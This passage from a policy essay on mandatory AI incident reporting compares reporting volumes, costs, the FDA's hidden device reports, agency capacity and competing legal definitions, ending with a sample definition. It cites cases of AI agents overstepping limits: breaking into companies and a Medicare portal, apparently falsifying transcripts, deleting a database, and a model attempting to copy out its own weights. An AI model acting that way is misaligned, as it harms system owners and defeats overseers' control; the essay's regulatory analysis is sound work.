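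Limiting reports to cases with a known death would reduce the number much further. At the US suicide rate of 14 per 100,000, about 112,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. The number of reports would be small mainly because OpenAI would rarely learn of these deaths. If it learned of one in 100, it would have about 1,100 to consider, and it could leave out those with no sign of a link to ChatGPT.

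The law could instead require one report for each underlying fault. For example, if a model handles talk of suicide well at first but becomes less reliable late in a long conversation, one report could cover thousands of such conversations. If 20 faults explained all the bad replies, OpenAI would file 20 reports.

| What OpenAI would have to report | Reports a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
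| Each user with signs of suicidal planning, every week | 62 million | OpenAI's 2025 estimate is right |
| Only cases where the model replied badly | 620,000 | 1% of replies are bad |
| Only deaths that OpenAI hears about | Up to 1,100 | It hears about 1% |
| Each underlying fault, once | 20 | 20 faults explain the bad replies |

Reporting by fault saves the agency far more work than it saves the developer, which still has to study the conversations to find out which ones share a fault.

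### What a report costs

The US government has estimated the cost of a reporting duty for cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, organisations such as hospitals and communications companies will have to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that CISA expected the rule to affect about 316,000 organisations and produce about 25,000 reports a year. MeriTalk put the cost over 11 years at $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the government, or about $12,000 per report.

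Filling in forms accounts for little of this cost. CISA expects a first report to take three hours and all the reports together to cost industry $79 million. Preserving logs and other records would cost about $306 million. Most of the rest, more than $1 billion, would go on reading the rule and working out whether and how it applies. That includes $432 million for nearly 13 million organisations that would only need to learn that the rule doesn't cover them.

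Only a few companies train frontier models, and they already know that the state laws cover them. Under an AI law, their lawyers would spend less time on whether the law applies and more on whether each event qualifies, which is slower to decide when the law uses a vague phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk."

Someone has to notice an event before anyone can decide whether to report it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also warn that monitors can produce so many alerts that checking them becomes a burden. A developer therefore has to pay for monitoring software, staff to check its alerts, and a way for customers to report what the software misses.

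Investigating an event can take far more work than reporting it. Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in but covered only part of what happened. A developer can't investigate every bad reply that thoroughly, but it may have to do some investigation to find out whether an event is reportable.

Reporting the same event to several government bodies adds to the work. Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control in 2027 and a patient in Europe dies as a result. The developer would probably have to report the death to California, New York, two Illinois agencies and, if it follows the code of practice, the EU's AI Office. The White House's task force would expect a disclosure too. The forms and deadlines differ, and the developer would have to keep six accounts consistent while it was still investigating.

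Investigating reports can also compromise users' privacy. To find out whether a suicidal user came to harm, OpenAI might have to read private conversations, connect the person's accounts and learn their real name. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names with codes, because users may still be identifiable. If a government collected records of 1.2 million people's suicidal thoughts each week, a leak would be dangerous, and people who knew about the records might stop asking for help. Reports about faults need much less personal information than reports about individuals.

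CISA's figures are rough, even though governments have much more experience with cyberattacks than with AI incidents. Its high estimate of the total number of reports, 464,000, is more than five times its low estimate of 84,000. The rule is also not yet in force. Poireault (2026) reports in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target date in May 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported on 10 November, in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, that the final version had been under White House review since 1 October. Its text is not public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so the scope and cost may have changed.

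### The FDA's hidden device reports

The FDA once had too many medical device reports to review individually, so it let companies summarise them. In the 1990s, after scandals over companies that hid device problems, new rules allowed criminal penalties for not reporting. About 15 reviewers then received thousands of reports a month. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, told Kaiser Health News that many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing" (*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*).

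Kessler proposed that makers of certain devices send the FDA a spreadsheet of injuries and malfunctions every three, six or twelve months. Reviewers could scan it for new problems or a sudden rise in known ones. Companies still had to report deaths individually. Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events* dates this alternative summary reporting programme to 1997, though Kessler recalled a launch in 2000. At first the programme covered only a few devices, and the FDA published the list.

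As the programme grew, the FDA stopped publishing the list. It granted 108 exemptions from individual reporting, according to MedTech Dive. Robert Califf, who had run the FDA, said he had never heard of the programme. The summaries filed under the exemptions did not appear in MAUDE, the public database that doctors and engineers use to check a device's record. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation, searched MAUDE and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

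The FDA began winding the programme down in mid-2017 and revoked many exemptions, but it still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports in the first nine months of 2018, according to a Kaiser Health News investigation published in March 2019. The FDA formally ended the programme that June and released the old reports, 5.7 million by Kaiser Health News' count and more than 6 million according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. The FDA attributed the decision to a law that required it to create a different summary programme, for malfunctions. Publicity probably hastened the end, and it clearly affected how the FDA handled staplers. The agency began a safety review of them soon after the investigation appeared and later tightened its oversight.

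The FDA had a reasonable case for batching, because it already knew that staplers misfired and its reviewers would have learned very little from yet another description of a misfire. But surgeons choosing a stapler didn't know what the FDA knew, and the number of misfires mattered to them even if the individual reports were repetitive. The FDA could have kept the batched spreadsheets and published the totals. Its replacement programme does something similar, with companies filing public summary reports.

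Batching also distorted the public figures. Reports about one company's surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after the company lost its exemption. Anyone who looked only at the public database might have concluded that the staples had become much more dangerous. Under a related exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, makers of pelvic mesh could file a single "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet listing as many as 1,175 patients. An AI rule that required one report per fault could mislead people in the same way unless each report included the number of people affected and the agency published that number.

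Companies also put events in the summaries that didn't belong there. Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 59 deaths in the files, only eight of which appeared to have been revised in later summaries. The FDA replied that these were 0.001% of all the reports. That error rate is low, but the programme's own rules treated deaths as too serious to batch. A developer filing quarterly totals of known chatbot failures could make the same mistake, and an agency would find it only by checking some of the underlying cases.

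### Who would read the reports?

California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's new office is part of a department that supervises banks and insurers. It is unclear how many AI specialists either office has. Gailmard and colleagues argue that money and expertise are even scarcer in state governments than in federal agencies, and the federal institute responsible for AI safety had a budget of only $10 million in fiscal 2024.

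The number of reports shouldn't be a problem under the current definition of a critical safety incident, since none of the well-known incidents of 2026 clearly qualified. A lack of expertise could be a problem, because the clause on deception requires officials to interpret an agent's behaviour. California's office gave its view of the Hugging Face break-in before the findings about falsified transcripts were published. An office with one or two people able to read such transcripts could have asked for them.

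A broader definition would require more staff. If an agency received 25,000 reports a year, the number CISA expects, and spent an hour on each, it would need about 12 people just to read them. The FDA had about 15 people for device reports when it decided it could not cope. CISA received $73.9 million for its programme in fiscal 2024, less than it had asked for, and later requested $116 million. Even so, it was trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

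Stanford HAI is more optimistic. It argues that a government can start small and work with partners, so a reporting system doesn't necessarily need a new agency or massive spending. Gailmard and colleagues suggest sending AI incidents to existing systems where possible. For example, the FDA would handle a faulty medical device, and NASA's aviation programme would handle a cockpit problem. Reports would then go to people who understand the harm, though not necessarily the model. Reports about one model would also be spread across several agencies, which would need a shared way to identify that model.

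### Ways to reduce the work

A short first report with later updates helps a developer meet a tight deadline, but it may not save much work overall. CISA expects a supplementary report to take 7.5 hours, more than twice as long as the first, and assumes that half of the organisations that report an incident will file one. Reporting the average incident would then take nearly seven hours. However, companies do most of the writing once they know what happened, and the agency still gets an early warning. California's short report and the EU code's regular updates already work roughly this way.

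Periodic totals save more work. A developer could report deaths and new kinds of failure individually, and send quarterly counts of minor failures that the agency already understands. The stapler case suggests that the agency, not the company, should decide which failures are familiar enough to batch. The agency should publish the list of those failures and the totals, and companies should keep the individual records so that reviewers can go back to them.

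Reports are easier to sort automatically when they have the same structure. In November 2026, CISA introduced a form on which companies say whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking or an insider, and describe the attacker's actions in standard terms. According to Mascellino, CISA expects better data to help it connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. A form for AI incidents could similarly use standard terms to record the model version, the type of task and the safeguard that failed. Language models could then group free-text descriptions and put the most urgent reports first.

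Software should rank reports for people to read without excluding any. If staff check 300 random reports from a low-priority pile of 20,000 and find nothing serious, the rule of three still allows for up to 1% of the pile, or 200 reports, to be serious. An agency also creates a conflict of interest if it sorts reports about a developer with that developer's own model. It could reduce this risk by using models from two companies and having people read the reports on which the models disagree.

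California, New York and Illinois should find it easy to accept one another's reports, since they define a critical safety incident in the same words. One form sent within 72 hours could satisfy all three if each state protected the contents equally well. The EU's definition is much broader, so a form shared with the EU would need extra sections for the AI Office.

The cyber rule shows how such an arrangement can fail. CIRCIA exempts an organisation that must already send another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable, provided that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. But Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) point out in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the proposed rule named no existing requirement that would qualify. The organisations affected include 72,000 defence contractors that already report incidents to the Department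 of Defense. The White House's national cyber director has since said that officials gave "a lot of attention" to fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). An AI law that promised mutual acceptance would be more useful if it named the accepted reports from the start.

### Do broad duties produce worse reports?

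Gailmard and colleagues argue that overly broad criteria make reports less informative, overwhelm agencies with minor ones, and make real threats harder to find. A company that could be fined for leaving something out may also report anything that might conceivably qualify. At CISA's public meetings in June 2026, several participants warned that its proposed definition would flood the agency with reports of little value. SB 53 creates a similar incentive to over-report, since a large developer can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much.

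The evidence for this is fairly weak. The people who spoke at CISA's meetings represent organisations that would have to file the reports, and nobody can test their prediction until the rule takes effect. The sharp rise in device reports once companies faced criminal penalties is stronger evidence. But the stapler reports were repetitive because staplers kept failing, and the number of them was useful information. The duplicate reports of automated-car crashes were a clearer case of waste, but they came from overlapping reporting duties, not from a broad definition.

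There is more evidence of too few reports than of too many. Most drug reactions go unreported, even in countries that require reports, and AI developers have reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity if they report. NASA's aviation programme also handles a very broad range of reports, though reporting to it is voluntary and there is no fine for failing to report.

Over-reporting is most likely when the wording is vague and an extra report adds very little burden for the company. An agency could check for this by recording which part of the definition each report relied on and whether the report turned out to qualify. If most of the non-qualifying reports relied on one phrase, the agency could clarify that phrase without changing the rest of the reporting duty.

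## What would a workable definition look like?

Current law does not clearly require companies to report some of the incidents that most worry governments. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives two recent examples. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google disclosed this nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The paper concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

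A workable definition also has to exclude some incidents. California's emergency office has told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, and that seems right. The agency would learn nothing about models from a report that someone stole payroll records from OpenAI. Hoefer describes a useful distinction in the federal guidance between ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, and control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble. Theft of a model's weights is the main exception, since the model is the target but the thief gains all of its capabilities.

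### What the main proposals would make reportable

Gailmard and colleagues would require developers to report three kinds of severe event: failures in safety-critical uses, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches. Companies that build products on the model, and their users, could voluntarily report these events or less severe harms. The FDA's drug and device systems already combine mandatory and voluntary reports, and they protect health workers from civil liability when they report voluntarily. The proposal covers only events that have already happened with models in use, so a worrying test result has no obvious place in it. The three categories would also need much more precise definitions before a company could be fined for ignoring them.

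A September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, published by the think tank GovAI, proposes to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Most of its other recommendations are meant to support reporting and investigation, including independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and trial "safe harbor" arrangements for companies that report early and candidly. Kara points out that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and AI firms' own announcements.

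These two proposals mostly concern different things. Gailmard and colleagues want to limit reporting to severe events, and Kara wants the duty to report to start earlier. A law could do both by covering only the gravest kinds of event, including near misses, from training onwards. Aviation has a roughly similar rule. One of the 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compare covers near mid-air collisions and is compulsory for pilots and air traffic controllers.

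California may soon expand its own law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom issued in September, cited individuals' apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents' efforts to defeat their developers' security. It led to a November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends expanded incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The announcement doesn't list the events that would become reportable, but it would be odd for the state to require outside testing throughout training and then exempt incidents during training from reporting. Governor-elect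 Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, puts more emphasis than the other proposals on making the current law, SB 53, work. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies decide how to manage their risks and disclose their reasons, and the state checks what they say. The report warns that California's early choices, including how to sort incident information by urgency, will shape how the state manages risk for years. It also accepts that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and it doesn't expect SB 53 to be final. This emphasis usefully corrects the other proposals, because a wider definition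 achieves little if nobody can identify the urgent reports.

Britain has no such law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

### Three ways to write the rule

The EU defines a serious incident by whether an AI system led to certain kinds of harm, regardless of how, so in principle the definition covers harms that nobody foresaw. However, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or only vaguely described, and that companies trying to build reporting procedures have widely criticised it. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems includes misclassifications, downtime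 and "unexpected behaviors" among its examples of an incident or malfunction. A popular chatbot probably does something unexpected every minute, so if the same reading applied to general-purpose models, the word "serious" would be almost the only limit on what had to be reported.

A harm test also excludes alarming events until they hurt someone. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta find it unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

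California's SB 53 instead uses a closed list of four items. A compliance officer can check an event against the list much more easily than decide whether a harm was serious. But a list fails when its drafters didn't foresee an event, or when they attached a condition that excludes the important cases, as SB 53's injury condition excluded the Hugging Face break-in.

Changing a closed list requires a new law. California has amended its data-breach statute several times, for example to add biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and Gailmard and colleagues cite this as a good model of gradual revision. But this process is slow for a technology that changes every few months, and SB 53's yearly review of definitions does not cover the definition of an incident.

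The remaining method is to list reportable events, add a catch-all clause, and let an agency update the list by regulation. Gailmard and colleagues want legislators to give agencies this power, and they also suggest scheduled reviews and expiry dates to keep the criteria current. New York's new office can already add reporting requirements.

This method can fail too. If the catch-all is worded as something like "any other serious event", the definition becomes as vague as a harm test. An agency with few specialists may never use its power to update the list, or it may add an item after every scandal and never remove one. Each change also makes the figures harder to compare. If an agency adds escapes by agents in 2028, the total will jump that year even if models have become safer. Sidhu and colleagues raise the same difficulty with categories of AI incident, which have to change as the technology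 does but lose their value for comparison if they change constantly. The agency could reduce this problem by continuing to publish totals under the old list.

An updatable list still looks like the best of the three methods because its faults are easier to control. Drafters can set a numerical threshold in the catch-all provision and require the agency to explain each change publicly. A general harm test that companies and regulators read differently is harder to fix, as is a closed list that only the legislature can amend.

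### Eight cases under four definitions

The table below applies the rules to eight invented cases, some of them close to real ones. It assumes that the model's developer is covered by both SB 53 and the EU rules. The last column uses the three headings that Gailmard and colleagues propose for compulsory reports, and applying them takes some guesswork.

| Case | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice | OECD definition | Two tiers |
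|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot | No. One death is below the catastrophic threshold, and nobody lost control of the model | Yes, if the developer reasonably suspects that an incident or malfunction led to the death | Serious incident, if using the chatbot led to the death | Mandatory if this counts as a safety-critical failure; otherwise voluntary |
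| A hospital tool suggests ten times the right dose, and a pharmacist catches it | No. Nobody was hurt | No, though it may appear as background in a later report | Hazard, which includes near misses | Voluntary |
| A criminal clones a woman's voice and cheats her father out of $40,000 | No. The loss is far below $1 billion, and a person directed the fraud | Probably not. Nothing malfunctioned, and the loss may not be "serious" | Incident. Misuse counts, and he lost property | Voluntary. The father or his bank could report it |
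| Agents in a test break into another company | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, and any deception may not meet the conditions | Unclear. The code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act exempts some testing | Incident if the company suffered harm; otherwise a hazard | Mandatory as a security breach, if the rule covers testing |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No, unless someone later dies or is injured as a result | Yes for companies that signed the code; doubtful under the Act alone | Hazard. The thief could cause harm later | Mandatory as a security breach |
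| A test shows that an unreleased model gives real help towards a biological weapon | Not as an incident. It may appear in a summary of risk from internal use | No. Nobody has suffered harm | Hazard | No clear place, since there was no event |
| An agent deletes an online shop's customer database | No. Nobody was hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion | Only if the loss counts as serious harm to property | Incident | Voluntary, unless the database supported something safety-critical |
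| A model tries to copy out its own weights, and a network control blocks it | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not. The weights never left | Hazard | Mandatory if the attempt counts as malicious behaviour |

SB 53 clearly covers none of the eight cases. This shows that California would learn little under the act before a disaster. It doesn't show how the act would handle a typical disaster, because the cases were chosen to fall near the edges of the definitions.

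The OECD definition has the opposite problem because it covers every case as an incident or a hazard. That breadth is useful to a researcher building a database, but a law that used the definition would put the father's $40,000 in the same class as a break-in by runaway agents. The EU rules handle the suicide and the stolen weights fairly well, at least for companies that signed the code, but they barely cover cases where a safeguard or good luck prevents the harm.

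The two-tier proposal sorts the cases most sensibly. Its main weakness is its treatment of testing, and Kara's recommendations would fix much of that by requiring reports of the break-in and the blocked copying attempt. They would probably also require reports of the overdose and many smaller mistakes, unless the law also set a minimum severity for near misses.

### A sample definition

A definition that combines these ideas might read as follows.

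A frontier developer must report any of these events, whether it happens in training, testing, internal use or public use:

1. Serious harm. A person died or was seriously injured, and the model may have caused or contributed to it.
2. Escape. With no instruction to do so, a model got past a safeguard meant to contain it, or it entered, altered or misused a computer system whose owner had not agreed to this.
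3. Loss of weights. Someone without permission obtained or altered weights that the developer had not published, or a model copied them out itself.
4. Serious near miss. An event could easily have led to one of the outcomes above, and only luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented it.
5. Dangerous capability. A test showed that a model could give substantially more help towards a mass-casualty weapon or attack than the developer had last told the agency.
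6. Other serious events. The model may have caused or contributed to more than $10 million in damage, or the agency has added this type of event to the list by public rule.

The developer need not report an attack on its own computers that does not affect a model, its weights or its safeguards. It may combine events with the same apparent cause in one report if it states how many there were and how many people they affected.

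The clause on serious harm uses the causal standard for medical devices, including the exception for cases where a qualified person can reasonably rule out the product as a cause. One victim is enough to require a report, because with a threshold of 50 an agency could take years to notice that something had changed. The clause leaves out breaches of fundamental rights, which the EU includes, because a developer can rarely tell from its logs whether an employer unlawfully rejected a job applicant, and an employment regulator is better placed to find out. The omission is still a loss, since a biased model could affect thousands of applicants at many companies before anyone connected the cases.

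The clause on escape adapts the "control incident" in the guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA, which covers actions that compromise an operator's "explicit or implicit policies". Implicit policies make sense in voluntary guidance, but under a law with fines, a developer would have to guess which unwritten limits counted, so the sample refers to safeguards and other people's computers instead. The 20 visa applications would be reportable because the model misused a live government website. An escape a researcher requested would not be reportable, but any further step the model took on its own would be.

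The clause on weights requires the developer to report a theft immediately, while the police still have some chance of finding the thief. The clause doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose developers have already made the weights public.

The near-miss clause excludes routine blocks by filters, but it includes a mistyped deletion command that failed by luck, if patients' lives depended on the records it would have deleted.

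The clause on dangerous capabilities borrows from clinical trials, where a company must promptly report unexpected adverse events. Each developer would first tell the agency what its model can do, then file a report if a test showed substantially more dangerous capabilities. A developer could avoid later reports by overstating the danger in its first disclosure, but the agency would then already have been warned. This is an advantage over a scheme based on safety claims, which rewards a developer for claiming as little as possible.

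The $10 million threshold in the catch-all is a guess. It is low enough to cover a large failure at one company and high enough that developers would not have to report every spreadsheet error. An agency should revise it after a year or two of reports.

The reporting deadline matters almost as much as the list of reportable events. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. If the deadline ran from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, as it does in New York, developers would have to submit a short first report early and correct it afterwards.

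### Which cases stay uncertain?

Under the sample definition, the developer would have to report the stolen weights and the break-in during testing, but not the cloned voice. The other five cases depend on facts or judgements that the wording can't settle.

The suicide is reportable if the chatbot may have contributed to it, but two reviewers could read the same conversations and disagree about that. The overdose is reportable if the pharmacist was the last check before the child received the drug, but the hospital has no duty to tell the developer about it. In the database case, someone has to estimate the damage, which for a small shop will be well under $10 million. If the agent had instead deleted a hospital's medication records, and staff had restored them from the only backup minutes before the evening doses, the same kind of mistake would probably count as a serious near miss.

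The developer must report the blocked attempt to copy weights if the network control was the last barrier. If two more barriers remained, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, unless the model had already got past an earlier safeguard meant to contain it. This rule encourages developers to add barriers, but also to claim afterwards that an untested barrier would have held. The agency could discourage such claims by counting only safeguards that the developer had tested against a similar attempt.

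The biological test is the hardest of the eight. Experts disagree about how much a model's help adds to what a capable person could find elsewhere, and a developer may run dozens of evaluations with conflicting results. Companies will interpret "substantially more" differently until the agency publishes examples.

The definition also leaves out most crimes in which a person directs the model, unless they kill or seriously injure someone or cause very large damage. The state-linked hacking campaign that misused Claude Code might not qualify. An agency could add such cases by rule, perhaps when an attacker has defeated a safeguard that other developers also rely on. Adding every crime that involved a model would overwhelm the agency with reports of scams.

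### What critics would change

People who worry about the reporting burden would first remove the clauses on near misses and dangerous capabilities. Words like "easily" and "substantially" lead cautious companies to report too much and reluctant ones too little. Gailmard and colleagues would probably leave lesser near misses in the voluntary tier, at least at first. A company's lawyers might also object to the clause on escape, since developers now run so many agents that small breaches of containment could be common. Allowing one report per cause would reduce the number of reports, but the developer would still have to investigate each breach to learn whether it shared a cause with an earlier one.

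Other critics would say the definition covers too few companies. Matias and Zhang point out that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. Meta's agent system, Muse, reached more than four million users soon after its release in September. The firms behind many of these tools don't train frontier models, so the sample definition wouldn't apply to them. California's legislators anticipated part of this objection. They wrote in SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

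Extending all six clauses to every maker of an agent tool would be expensive, because thousands of small firms would have to work out whether the rule applied to them. A more reasonable rule would give deployers and smaller developers only the clauses on serious harm and escape, which describe events a small firm could recognise without a research team. These firms could send a copy of each report to the developer of the underlying model, which might then notice the same fault elsewhere.

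Not all companies want a narrower rule. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but, since the Hugging Face break-in, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened. That doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular clause, and it is easier for a company to support a stronger law in general than to accept a duty to report its own near misses.

If legislators could not agree on the near-miss and capability clauses, they could adopt both with an expiry date. After two years, the agency could use the reports it had received to check whether companies apply "easily" and "substantially" in the same way. Legislators could then renew the clauses, tighten the wording or let them lapse.
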